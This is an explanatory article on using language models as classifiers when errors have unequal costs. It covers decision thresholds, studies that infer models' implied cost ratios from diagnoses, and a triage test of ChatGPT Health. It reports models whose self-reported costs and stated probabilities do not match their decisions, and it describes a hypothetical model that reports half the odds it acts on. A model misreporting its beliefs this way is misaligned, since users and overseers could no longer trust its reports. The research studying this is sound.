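# Language Models as Classifiers When One Kind of Error Costs More Than the Other

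## Error costs, probabilities and the correct threshold

A binary classifier sorts cases into two groups, for example by deciding whether a post breaks a forum's rules or whether a patient needs emergency care. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, now do much of this sorting, often with only a written instruction to define the task. Like any classifier, they make two kinds of error: false positives, which flag a case that should have passed, and false negatives, which pass a case that should have been flagged. One kind usually does more damage than the other. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has an exact rule for taking this difference into account, which predates language models by decades.

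Suppose a forum user writes to another, "I know where you park." This may be a threat or a joke between friends, and given the available evidence, the probability of a threat is 0.2. If a flag only sends the post to a human moderator, a false alarm wastes a minute, and the forum's managers may reasonably consider a missed threat ten times as bad. The classifier should then flag the post. Now suppose that a flag closes the author's account at once, and that other users would soon report any real threat the classifier missed. The managers may now consider a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss, and the classifier should let the same post pass, even though the probability of a threat is still 0.2.

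### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the case is a true one (here, a threat), c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative. Assume for the moment that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging is a mistake only if the post is harmless, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × c_FP. Passing is a mistake only if the post is a threat, so the expected cost of passing is p × c_FN. Flagging is the better choice, or at least as good, when

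(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN.

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP ≤ p × (c_FP + c_FN), and dividing by the sum of the costs gives the rule:

flag when p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold. The table applies it to the post at p = 0.2. Each cost ratio is given as false negative to false positive, with the less costly error set to 1.

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Expected cost of flagging | Expected cost of passing | Better decision |
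|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 0.091 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 | Flag |
| 1:1 | 0.500 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | Pass |
| 1:10 | 0.909 | 0.8 × 10 = 8.0 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | Pass |

For this post, the decision changes at a cost ratio of 4:1, where both options have an expected cost of 0.8. The threshold falls more slowly as the cost ratio rises. Doubling the ratio from 1:1 to 2:1 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33, while doubling it from 10:1 to 20:1 lowers the threshold only from 0.091 to 0.048.

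The standard statement of the rule in machine learning comes from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). Multiplying every cost by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every cost, changes no decision. Elkan observes that the whole table of costs reduces to one number for the purpose of making decisions. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about fairness research, where only the relative costs matter. A prompt that sets the costs of the two errors at 1 and 10 therefore poses the same problem as one that sets them at 100 and 1,000.

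The formula still holds when correct decisions also have consequences, provided c_FP is the extra cost of flagging a harmless case compared with passing it, and c_FN is the extra cost of passing a true case compared with flagging it. Elkan's example is a bank that must approve or refuse a credit card transaction. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate transaction earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. For a $1,000 purchase, a false positive costs $40 (the $20 of annoyance plus $20 in lost earnings) and a false negative costs $1,020, so the threshold is 40/1,060, or just under 4%. For a $50 purchase, the threshold is 23%. If a transaction has a 10% chance of fraud, the bank should therefore refuse it at $1,000, even though nine in ten such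 transactions are legitimate, and approve it at $50.

In a medical model by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, set out in full in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), a doctor must treat or withhold treatment without knowing whether the patient has the disease. The benefit B is what a sick patient gains from treatment, and the harm H is what a healthy person loses by it. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), which is the formula above with H as the false-positive cost and B as the false-negative cost. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) considers a doctor who can also order a test first. There are then two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and orders the test in between, where it is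 worth its risks. Classification with a language model that may decline to answer has the same structure.

Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the derivation assumes that the probabilities and the values are independent of each other, and that some medical problems violate this assumption. When doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot, that event is counted twice, once as a probability and again as a cost. A moderation policy that defined a "harmful" post by the amount of harm it causes would risk the same double counting.

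*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) offers a small check of whether the formula finds the threshold with the lowest total cost in practice. It uses alerts of the kind that reach a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's network for attacks. With a cost of 10 for a missed attack and 1 for a false alarm, the formula gives a threshold of 0.0909. For two conventional classifiers with calibrated probabilities, total cost was lowest near that threshold and rose quickly at higher ones because more attacks were missed.

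### Curves, operating points and beliefs

A threshold splits a ranking of cases in two, but it can't improve the ranking. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) illustrate this in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In their example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either. Lowering the cut-off from 30 to 20 catches more diseased eyes but also flags more healthy ones. The detection and false-alarm rates rise and fall together, and only better evidence, with less overlap between the two groups, can improve one without worsening the other.

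A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other cases that it flags. Each point on the curve is called an operating point. A very high threshold puts the classifier in the lower left corner, where it flags almost nothing, and a very low one puts it in the upper right, where it flags nearly everything.

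Discrimination is the height of the ROC curve, usually measured by the area under it (AUROC), which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. Given one mammogram from a woman with cancer and one from a woman without, a radiologist with an AUROC of 0.75 identifies the one from the woman with cancer 75% of the time. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology and engineering from which these ideas come, also uses d′ (d-prime), the distance between the average evidence for true cases and for other cases, in standard deviations. A second measure, the criterion, measures how readily the judge says yes. It is zero when the judge makes both errors at the same rate and negative when the judge leans towards yes.

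Swets and colleagues use mammography as a numerical example. A radiologist who acts at a 5% probability of cancer might have a true-positive rate of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.20. Acting at 2% might raise those rates to 0.95 and 0.50, which means finding 15 more cancers in every 100 and raising 30 more false alarms among every 100 healthy women. On the usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width, d′ is 1.68 at the 5% threshold and 1.64 at the 2% threshold, so the radiologist's ability to discriminate has barely changed, while the criterion has moved from 0 to −0.82. By the threshold formula, acting at 5% is right if a missed cancer is considered 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and acting at 2% is right if the ratio is 49:1.

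A classifier can have a good ROC curve without being calibrated. When a calibrated classifier gives cases a probability of 20%, about 20% of them are true cases. A classifier that halved all its probabilities would rank cases in the same order and keep its AUROC, but a post that should get 0.16 would get 0.08 and fall below a threshold of 0.091. Elkan describes a common real example, naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that tends to rank cases well but push their probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

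When costs change, only a classifier's operating point on its curve should change, because costs are not evidence about which class a case belongs to. Learning that a missed tumour is more dangerous than anyone had supposed does not make a patient more likely to have a tumour. Developers often make a classifier cost-sensitive by changing the mix of its training examples instead (at a cost ratio of 10:1, a learner with a threshold of 0.5 would need only a tenth of the negative examples). Elkan derives the correct formula for doing this, but argues that it has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. He recommends training on the data as they are, then using the estimated probability and the costs to make each decision.

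### Where the base rate belongs

The base rate is the share of true cases in the population, and it affects the decision by changing p. Elkan proves a formula for converting a probability from one population to another when only the base rate differs. In terms of odds, the formula multiplies the case's old odds by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old base-rate odds. Suppose that 0.2 was the right probability for the forum post when 10% of similar posts were threats. On a forum where only 1% are, the same post has a probability of about 0.022 of being a threat. The threshold at 10:1 is still 0.091, so the post now falls below it and is allowed through.

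This can look like a contradiction to anyone who meets the ROC version of the rule first. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived it in 1954, and in the simple case where correct decisions cost nothing it puts the best operating point where the slope of the curve equals

(share of other cases / share of true cases) × (c_FP / c_FN).

The formula for the slope includes the base rate as well as the costs because an ROC curve plots rates within each group and so leaves out how large the groups are. The slope at any point is the likelihood ratio of the evidence at the cut-off, meaning how much more often that evidence occurs among true cases than among others. Multiplying this ratio by the base-rate odds gives the odds that the case is a true one, which turns the slope formula back into the threshold on p. If a system's probabilities already account for how common threats are, lowering the threshold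 for the same reason counts the base rate twice.

### Three ways to get a decision from a language model

All of this assumes that the classifier outputs a probability, but a language model outputs text. Researchers obtain its decisions in three ways, which measure slightly different things.

The simplest method is to have the model write a label such as "flag" or "pass", with or without written reasoning beforehand. Each prompt then yields only one operating point, and the label reflects both how likely the model considers a true case and how it weighs the two kinds of error. If the model misses many true cases, it may be poor at distinguishing them from the rest, or it may rank cases well but apply too high a threshold. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) stress in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* that these faults need different remedies, and that testing only the model's default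 behaviour cannot tell them apart.

A second method is to ask the model to state a probability. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues ask for the probability and the decision in separate queries, so that neither answer influences the other. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, do the same with diagnoses, and treat the written probability as a proxy for the belief behind the model's decision. The two may differ, but their results changed little when they elicited the probabilities differently. Written probabilities also vary between runs, so Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, average five answers to get a reference belief. Written probabilities are convenient because ordinary software can apply any threshold to them, and one set of answers is enough to plot a whole ROC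 curve.

The third source is the model's next-token probabilities. Before it writes each token (a word or part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds up the probabilities of the variants of "HIGH" and of "LOW" when the model must classify a patient's diabetes risk, then divides the "HIGH" total by the sum of the two totals. If the variants of "HIGH" total 0.63 and those of "LOW" 0.27, the score is 0.7. This gives a graded answer even when the written label never changes, but it requires access to the token probabilities, which not every provider allows.

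That 0.7 is the model's probability of writing "HIGH", which ought to depend on the costs as well as the risk, so it shouldn't be read as a 70% risk of diabetes. If a model applied a 10:1 cost ratio correctly and always wrote the label to which it gave the higher probability, it would have to give "HIGH" more than half the probability for every patient whose risk it put above 0.091. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a model that must choose with a single token exactly follows the conditional logit rule, a standard model of consumer choice in which an option becomes more likely as its utility rises. Under that interpretation, the raw token scores are utilities that already include the model's preferences.

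### What correct reasoning about costs requires

The theory implies four requirements, and a model can meet all of them even if its probability estimates are inaccurate. If it applies the error costs correctly to badly calibrated estimates, its errors come from the estimates.

The model's beliefs must not change when only the costs change. Suppose the model gives a post a probability of 0.05 when nobody has mentioned costs. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the post should pass. But if the mention of costly misses raises the reported probability to 0.15, the model will flag the post, and its decision will look consistent with that probability. The cost has then counted twice, once in the belief and once in the threshold. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues look for this belief distortion by comparing the reference belief with the probability that the model reports alongside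 its decision. Because answers vary by chance, they first work out how large a gap to expect from a model with no distortion.

A model must also flag more cases when false negatives become more costly, and fewer when false positives do. Liu and colleagues test both directions, because a model that only reacted to a large number in the prompt would change its decisions in the same direction for a cost ratio of 20:1 as for 1:20.

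A model must move its threshold by the right amount as well as in the right direction. If a model is told that misses are ten times as bad as false alarms and lowers its threshold from 0.5 to only 0.4, it will still leave the post at 0.2 unflagged, along with every other case between the correct threshold of 0.091 and 0.4. Checking the size of the change requires the model's probabilities as well as its decisions, because a rise in the number of flags does not by itself show where the threshold now lies.

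Finally, the decision must stay the same when the problem is reworded. Liu and colleagues state each ratio in three phrasings, including one that refers to false negatives and another that refers to missed diagnoses and unnecessary alerts. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues recast each problem in eight forms, including an insurance purchase and a bet, all with the same threshold. In one of their cases, a college must decide whether to support a student who may drop out. Needless support costs 100 and failing to step in costs 1,000, so the threshold is 0.091. An insurance policy with a premium of 100 against a loss of 1,100 has the same threshold, because a buyer who goes without cover and suffers the loss is 1,000 worse off than if they had paid the premium. A model that supports the student but turns down the policy at the same probability is responding to the wording.

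## Inferring a model's cost ratio from its decisions

A model that receives no instructions about costs still has a threshold, and the position of that threshold shows how much worse it treats one error than the other. Economists similarly infer what shoppers value from what they buy, and call the result a revealed preference. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues apply this method to language models that diagnose patients. They compare the cost ratio implied by a model's decisions with the ratio the model reports, and test whether a cost prompt, which tells the model how bad each error is, can change the implied ratio.

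### Fitting costs to decisions

For each patient, the researchers ask the model for the probability of a certain disease. This probability is the model's stated belief. In a separate conversation, they ask the model for a decision about the same patient. They then look for the costs that best explain the decisions across many patients, given the stated beliefs. The ratio of those costs is the implied cost ratio.

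If a model has only two options and always switches between them at the same probability, the threshold formula is enough to infer its cost ratio. Suppose a model flags every post to which it gives a probability above 0.2 and passes every post below that. Setting c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN) equal to 0.2 gives c_FN = 4 × c_FP, so the implied cost ratio is 4:1. In general, a switch at a stated probability of t implies a ratio of (1 − t)/t, which is 1:1 for a switch at 0.5 and 19:1 at 0.05.

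Real decisions are messier. The same model might pass one post at 0.23 and flag another at 0.18, so that no cut-off fits all its decisions. Yamin and colleagues therefore fit a logit model, in which the option with the lower expected cost is the more likely choice but not a certain one. With two options, the probability of a flag is

1 / (1 + exp(−[p × c_FN − (1 − p) × c_FP] / β)).

The expression in square brackets is the expected saving from flagging instead of passing. At the threshold the saving is zero, and the model flags half the time. β measures how random the choices are. When β is close to zero, the model almost always takes the option with the lower expected cost, and when β is very large, it chooses almost at random.

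Only the ratio of the costs can be recovered, because the formula divides them by β. With β at 1, costs of 1 and 4 give a 62% chance of a flag at a stated belief of 0.3, while costs of 5 and 20 give a 92% chance. But costs of 1 and 4 with β at 0.2 also give 92%, so high costs and low randomness look the same in the data. In all three cases, the model becomes more likely than not to flag above a stated belief of 0.2. Yamin and colleagues follow the usual practice of fixing β at 1 and reporting only ratios. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits a model from the same family to 240 choices between two options, and uses the coefficients to estimate how much extra a language model would pay for a given feature.

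In the diagnosis study, the models could also defer, which creates two thresholds like those of the doctor who can order a test. Suppose a false positive costs 1, a false negative 4 and a deferral 0.4. Ruling out the disease has the lowest expected cost when its probability is below 0.1, diagnosing it does above 0.6, and deferring does in between. If deferral costs only 0.05, the model should defer for every patient between 0.0125 and 0.95. If it costs more than 0.8, the model should never defer. The fit now yields two ratios, one for false negatives and one for deferrals, each relative to the cost of a false positive.

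### Four diagnosis tasks

Two of the four tasks use real patient data. The structural heart disease task uses heart tracings and other records from Columbia University Medical Center, and the diabetes task uses answers to a large US health survey. The other two tasks, fever and colic in young children, come from probability models that a paediatric expert built. The researchers could calculate how common each condition was among similar patients, which gave them a reference probability to compare with each stated belief.

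The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. All date from 2025, and the results may not hold for their successors.

The decision prompt asked the model whether it could decide if the patient was likely to have the condition, and what it would decide if it had to. A "no" to the first question counted as a deferral. In several settings the models deferred almost every time, which pushed the implied cost of deferral close to zero. That left few diagnoses from which to infer how the models weighed a miss against a false alarm.

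The wording may have contributed to this. Asking whether a model *can* decide is partly a question about its confidence, and the prompt stated no penalty for answering "no". The word "likely" also matters because, taken literally, it means a probability above 0.5, however dangerous a missed case would be. A model that read it this way would appear to have a cost ratio of 1:1 even if it would recommend treatment at a much lower probability. The implied ratios therefore apply to this particular question, and a prompt about starting treatment or ordering a scan might produce different ones.

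### What the models reported about their own costs

Yamin and colleagues asked each model to report the relative costs of a false positive, a false negative and a deferral, first for the disease in general and then for individual patients. For each patient, they used the reported costs and the model's stated belief to calculate which option had the lowest expected cost, then checked whether the model had chosen it. They ran the same check with the fitted costs.

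| Model | Matches with costs reported in general | Matches with costs reported for each patient | Matches with fitted costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

At minimal reasoning, GPT-5's self-reported costs matched its decisions less often than a random choice among the three options, which would match a third of them. All the models reported a higher cost for a false negative, relative to a false positive, than their decisions implied. GPT-5 also overstated the cost of deferral at both settings.

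Fitted costs have an advantage over self-reported costs because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they used for scoring. Fitted costs also score well when a model hardly varies its answers. For GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, they matched 98.6% of the diabetes decisions and self-reported costs matched none, most likely because the model deferred for nearly everyone. A very low deferral cost would predict that behaviour whether or not the model weighed anything.

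In four of the 16 combinations of model and task, however, at least one kind of self-report matched more decisions than the fitted costs did. Three of the four involved Llama. On the heart disease task, the costs Llama reported for individual patients matched 68% of its decisions, against 49.5% for the fitted costs. This can happen because fitting maximises the probability of the whole set of decisions under the logit model rather than the number of matches. It can also happen because the fitted costs were the same for every patient, while the costs reported for individual patients could vary.

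It is also somewhat unclear what a mismatch means. The researchers asked what the relative costs "should be" in a system that supports doctors' decisions, where deferral meant sending the patient for further testing. A model could answer that question sensibly without describing its own behaviour. The low match rates are good evidence that a user cannot learn a model's operating threshold by asking about costs in this way, but weaker evidence that models lack any knowledge of their own thresholds.

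Other research has found that the option to abstain strongly affects such comparisons. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that models say they prefer with those they favour in dilemmas. When the models could also abstain in the dilemmas, they stayed neutral so often that the correlation between the two fell to around zero or below.

### How far cost prompts move the ratio

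To test whether users can set the ratio, Yamin and colleagues added explicit costs for each error and for deferral to the decision prompt, then fitted the costs again. They measured movement on a logarithmic scale from 0 (the original ratio) to 1 (the target). If a model starts at 1:1 and the target is 8:1, a new ratio of 4:1 is two-thirds of the way, because reaching 8:1 takes three doublings and the model has made two. The researchers counted anything from 80% to 120% of the distance as approximately on target. This margin is fairly generous, since in this example it includes any ratio from about 5.3:1 to 12.1:1.

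The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but by very different amounts. With high reasoning, GPT-5's ratios were the most likely to land approximately on target, and they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, they moved the wrong way in 25% and were the most likely to move the right way but not far enough. DeepSeek-R1's ratios moved the wrong way more often than any other model's, and Llama's were the most likely to overshoot. Across models, the ratio of false negatives to false positives moved the wrong way more often than the ratio of deferrals to false positives.

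The cost prompt still asked whether the patient was "likely" to have the condition. Taken literally, that question has the same answer whatever the costs, so the wording may explain some of the undershooting. A study of emergency triage reuses this method with other prompts, and researchers from the same group have fine-tuned models to apply stated costs.

The practical purpose of a cost prompt is to reduce the total cost of errors. The researchers predicted this reduction from the stated beliefs. They calculated the decisions a perfectly consistent agent would make with the original fitted costs and with the target costs, then compared the total cost of the two sets of decisions using the patients' true conditions. The correlation between the predicted reduction and the one the prompt actually produced was 0.56. The prediction helped identify which cases would benefit most, but it accounted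 for only about 31% of the variation.

When the researchers replaced the target costs in this calculation with costs fitted to the decisions made after the prompt, the correlation rose to 0.91. They conclude that the first prediction fell short mainly because the models had not fully adopted the requested costs, and that the models' behaviour still made sense as a combination of beliefs and costs. The result supports describing the behaviour this way, since the beliefs came from prompts that never mentioned costs. But the 0.91 correlation doesn't measure how well anyone could forecast a prompt's effect, because the fitted costs come from the same decisions the calculation is used to explain.

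### Supplying a probability also changes the implied costs

If a model's beliefs and costs are separate, giving it a better probability should improve its decisions without changing its cost ratio. Yamin and colleagues tested this by adding the reference probability to the decision prompt. The models became more decisive, and the implied cost of deferral rose relative to that of a false positive. Predictions that assumed unchanged costs had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual reduction in cost, so the predicted reductions were, if anything, larger in settings where cost fell less. Using the new implied costs raised the correlation to 0.75, although these costs were also inferred from the decisions under study.

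In a second, more revealing version of the test, the researchers gave the model the numerical belief it had stated in another conversation, which added no new information about the patient. If the model had already been basing its decisions on that belief, with fixed costs, repeating the number should have changed very little, but the implied ratios again changed substantially. For GPT-5 at high reasoning, the share of decisions that matched the fitted costs rose from 74.6% to 100%.

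Yamin and colleagues interpret the change as a shift in the preferences that govern the model's choices, but two other explanations fit the same data. The number may have made the first question in the prompt easier, because a model that reads "the probability is 0.7" can easily answer that it is able to decide whether the disease is likely. Or the model may not have been using its stated belief in the original decisions, and only started to do so when the number appeared in the prompt. The logit model cannot separate these explanations, because a decision depends on both the belief and the costs, and an error in one appears as a change in the other.

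### Whether models act on their stated beliefs

The method depends on the model's stated belief being close to the one behind its decision. To test the effect of small errors in the stated beliefs, Yamin and colleagues added random noise that shifted them by about 10% on average. The median change in the original cost ratios was at most 1% to 2.5%. They also averaged five answers for each patient, in case each answer was a noisy report of a steadier underlying belief, and this changed the original ratios by less than 2%. The averaging check is more convincing because repeated answers from the same model varied by more than the added noise.

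They then asked for probabilities with the error costs in the prompt, to test whether stating the costs distorts the models' beliefs. GPT-5 at high reasoning was almost unaffected, while Llama's probabilities moved by about twice their normal variation. For the other models, the implied cost ratio of false negatives to false positives changed little depending on which set of probabilities was used, with median changes of 0.12 to 0.20. The median change for Llama was 0.59, so its implied costs are less certain.

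None of these checks can establish that the stated belief is the right one to use. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem with the same models and tasks, using 200 patients per task and five repetitions. The paper distinguishes this problem from accuracy. A model may state a wrong probability and act on it, in which case its stated belief explains its decisions well, or it may state a well-calibrated probability that has little to do with what it decides.

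The main test checks whether a model's stated probability of disease includes all the information about the disease that the model uses in its decisions. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in only some of the patients to whom it gives a 30% probability of having it. If the 30% includes all that information, the disease should be equally common in the diagnosed and undiagnosed groups. If half of the diagnosed patients have it and only a fifth of the others do, the decisions contain information that the stated probability omits. The test assumes nothing about how the model weighs errors, except that the weights depend only on the decision and on whether the patient has the disease.

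All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. The researchers measured how much information the stated beliefs left out by training a conventional statistical model to predict the disease, first from the belief alone and then from the belief and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the prediction error. It also shows the variation in stated beliefs from the later study, where 0.10 means a typical difference of ten percentage points.

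| Model | Average reduction in error from adding the decision | Variation between repeated answers | Variation when costs are mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The gaps were modest for every model except Llama, and the reduction in error was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations. Heart disease accounted for four of those eight, with an average reduction of 16%. The revealed-preference study describes the earlier results as showing strong consistency between beliefs and decisions. That description is fair for GPT-5 on fever or diabetes but generous for heart disease, where every model's decisions contained information that its stated beliefs did not.

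A model can fail the test without withholding information. Random variation in the stated belief would produce the same pattern, because the decision would then provide a second measurement of the underlying belief. A model that considered a missed fever worse in a newborn than in an older child would also produce it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* rules out costs that vary with the patient's details, because some set of such costs could explain any behaviour.

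The second test is whether a model's decisions change in the right direction as its stated probability changes. With two options, a model should diagnose the disease more often as its stated probability rises. With deferral as a third option, the researchers sorted patients into five groups by stated probability and checked whether any consistent ordering of the three actions fit the changes between groups. In nine of the 16 combinations, decisions clearly moved in the right direction. Six fit only a weaker version of the rule, which allows decisions to stay the same between groups, and one, Llama on fever, broke the rule. The results were weakest for diabetes, perhaps because some models hardly varied their decisions there.

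This evidence is about averages over many patients, and the link between a model's beliefs and its choices can be weaker within a single decision. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed models as they reasoned about moves in simple grid worlds described in text. The models reported less uncertainty as they got closer to committing to a move, but individual changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in the move they preferred.

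A model's stated probabilities can also guide its decisions without being consistent with one another. If a doctor doesn't know whether a patient smokes, the probability of disease should equal the average of the probabilities for smokers and non-smokers, weighted by how likely the patient is to be each. The language models usually broke this rule by much more than a conventional statistical model did, and those that did best on the other tests did not reliably do best on this one. When the models were told that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, which rewards honest reporting, the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed no more than they normally did between repetitions, while Llama's changed considerably more.

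The researchers prove that, without assumptions about the model's costs, stated beliefs and decisions alone cannot establish more than that a model passes both main tests. A model that passes behaves like some nearly rational agent that holds the stated belief, but it could still hold a different belief and misreport it.

This limit affects the implied cost ratio. Suppose a model acts on a 4:1 ratio, and so switches at a probability of 0.2, but always reports half the odds it acts on. Its decisions will switch at a stated belief of 0.11, and the fitted ratio will be 8:1. The model would pass both tests, because its stated belief still contains all the information in its real belief and still rises with it. If a cost prompt then specified 6:1 and the model followed it exactly, the fitted ratio would rise from 8:1 to 12:1. The steering test would count this as a move in the wrong direction,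 because 6:1 is lower than the original fitted ratio.

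## Emergency triage: telling frontier models what each error costs

Triage is the first decision about how urgently a patient needs care. A missed emergency can kill the patient, while an unnecessary trip to hospital mainly wastes time and money. In early 2026, a test of OpenAI's consumer product ChatGPT Health found that it missed about half of the clear emergencies. Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University later gave the same cases to six language models. They inferred each model's cost ratio from its decisions, then tested whether the models would apply other ratios when told to.

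### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 to give the public health guidance, including how soon to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it on the product's website two days later and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians assigned each of the 60 vignettes to one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

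Each vignette had 16 variants, which combined the patient's race (white or Black) and sex with two optional additions. One was a remark, such as a friend's assurance that it was nothing serious, and the other was an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance or transport. The tool had to answer each of the 960 prompts with a short explanation, one of four letters and a confidence score.

Of the 960 responses, 64 concerned clear emergencies. In 31 of these (48%), the tool sent the patient to the emergency department, and in the other 33 it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplementary tables show that all 64 came from four vignettes, which describe only two conditions: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood.

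| Emergency | Information in the vignette | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Symptoms and history only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | With clinical findings | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms and history only | 0 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | With clinical findings | 5 of 16 |

The asthma attack therefore accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. Later in January the researchers tried four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and the tool missed none of the 128 variants. Including them lowers the miss rate from 52% to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the test contains.

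The supplementary tables also allow a count of the false alarms. The tool sent 35 of the 160 patients who needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours to the emergency department, along with 15 of the 64 for whom the physicians had accepted either that level of urgency or a wait of weeks. It sent nobody there who could safely stay at home. In total, about 50 of 512 patients (10%) were false alarms, and nearly all of them needed care fairly soon.

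The tool's explanations suggest that it detected the danger in at least some of the cases it missed. For the asthma patient, it described the raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In the other scenario, it identified early or mild ketoacidosis and still advised waiting for an appointment. Ramaswamy and colleagues think it confused ketoacidosis, which is always an emergency, with ordinary high blood sugar. If so, the error came from a gap in medical knowledge. But a tool that recognised the danger could have given the same answers if it required near-certainty before sending anyone to hospital.

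The obstacles to care were the part of the test that came closest to changing the relative harm of the two errors, since an unnecessary hospital visit is worse for a patient without insurance. They had no significant effect on the recommendations, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

### Objections to the test

In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer objected that the emergencies covered only two conditions, and that the test did not amount to 960 separate trials because varying race, sex and other factors hardly changed the answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted that the sample of emergencies was small, but replied that the failures were unambiguous and could seriously harm patients. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said more narrowly in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the tool had recognised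 textbook emergencies but had trouble when the urgency depended on how the illness would develop.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design misrepresented how the product performs in real conversations. According to Medical Economics, the company also argues that users can normally answer follow-up questions. The test prompt required the tool to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked for more information. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that real users give less complete information than a physician's vignette does, and that the tool is therefore unlikely to do better with them.

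*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) disputes that inference. Real patients leave things out and describe symptoms misleadingly, but a chatbot can also question them, so it could miss more or fewer emergencies in use than in the vignettes. This seems right, and it means neither side can tell from these vignettes how often the product misses emergencies in use.

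The critics also ran their own experiments on five models, but not on ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. They used 17 scenarios that language models had written under a clinician's direction. The models chose the correct level of urgency 63.6% of the time with the original instructions, and 70.1% of the time when the scenarios read like a patient's message and the models could answer freely. The difference was much larger when the critics changed only the form of the answer for a single asthma case and kept the clinical content the same.

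| Model | Sent to emergency care, one of four letters required | Sent to emergency care, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Changing the form of an answer doesn't change the evidence about the patient or the consequences of an error, so it shouldn't change the decision. It did in three models, which is good evidence that a model can recognise an emergency and still choose the wrong letter.

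However, the result did not hold for the original prompts. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera tested five models on one variant each of the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes, without clinical findings. With the original wording, the models recommended emergency care in six of ten answers. When the researchers removed the format instructions, the two language models that scored the replies agreed that only five of 40 recommended emergency care, and disagreed about another three. The researchers describe these effects as mixed, but most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The evidence supports their claim that format matters, but not the stronger claim in their title.

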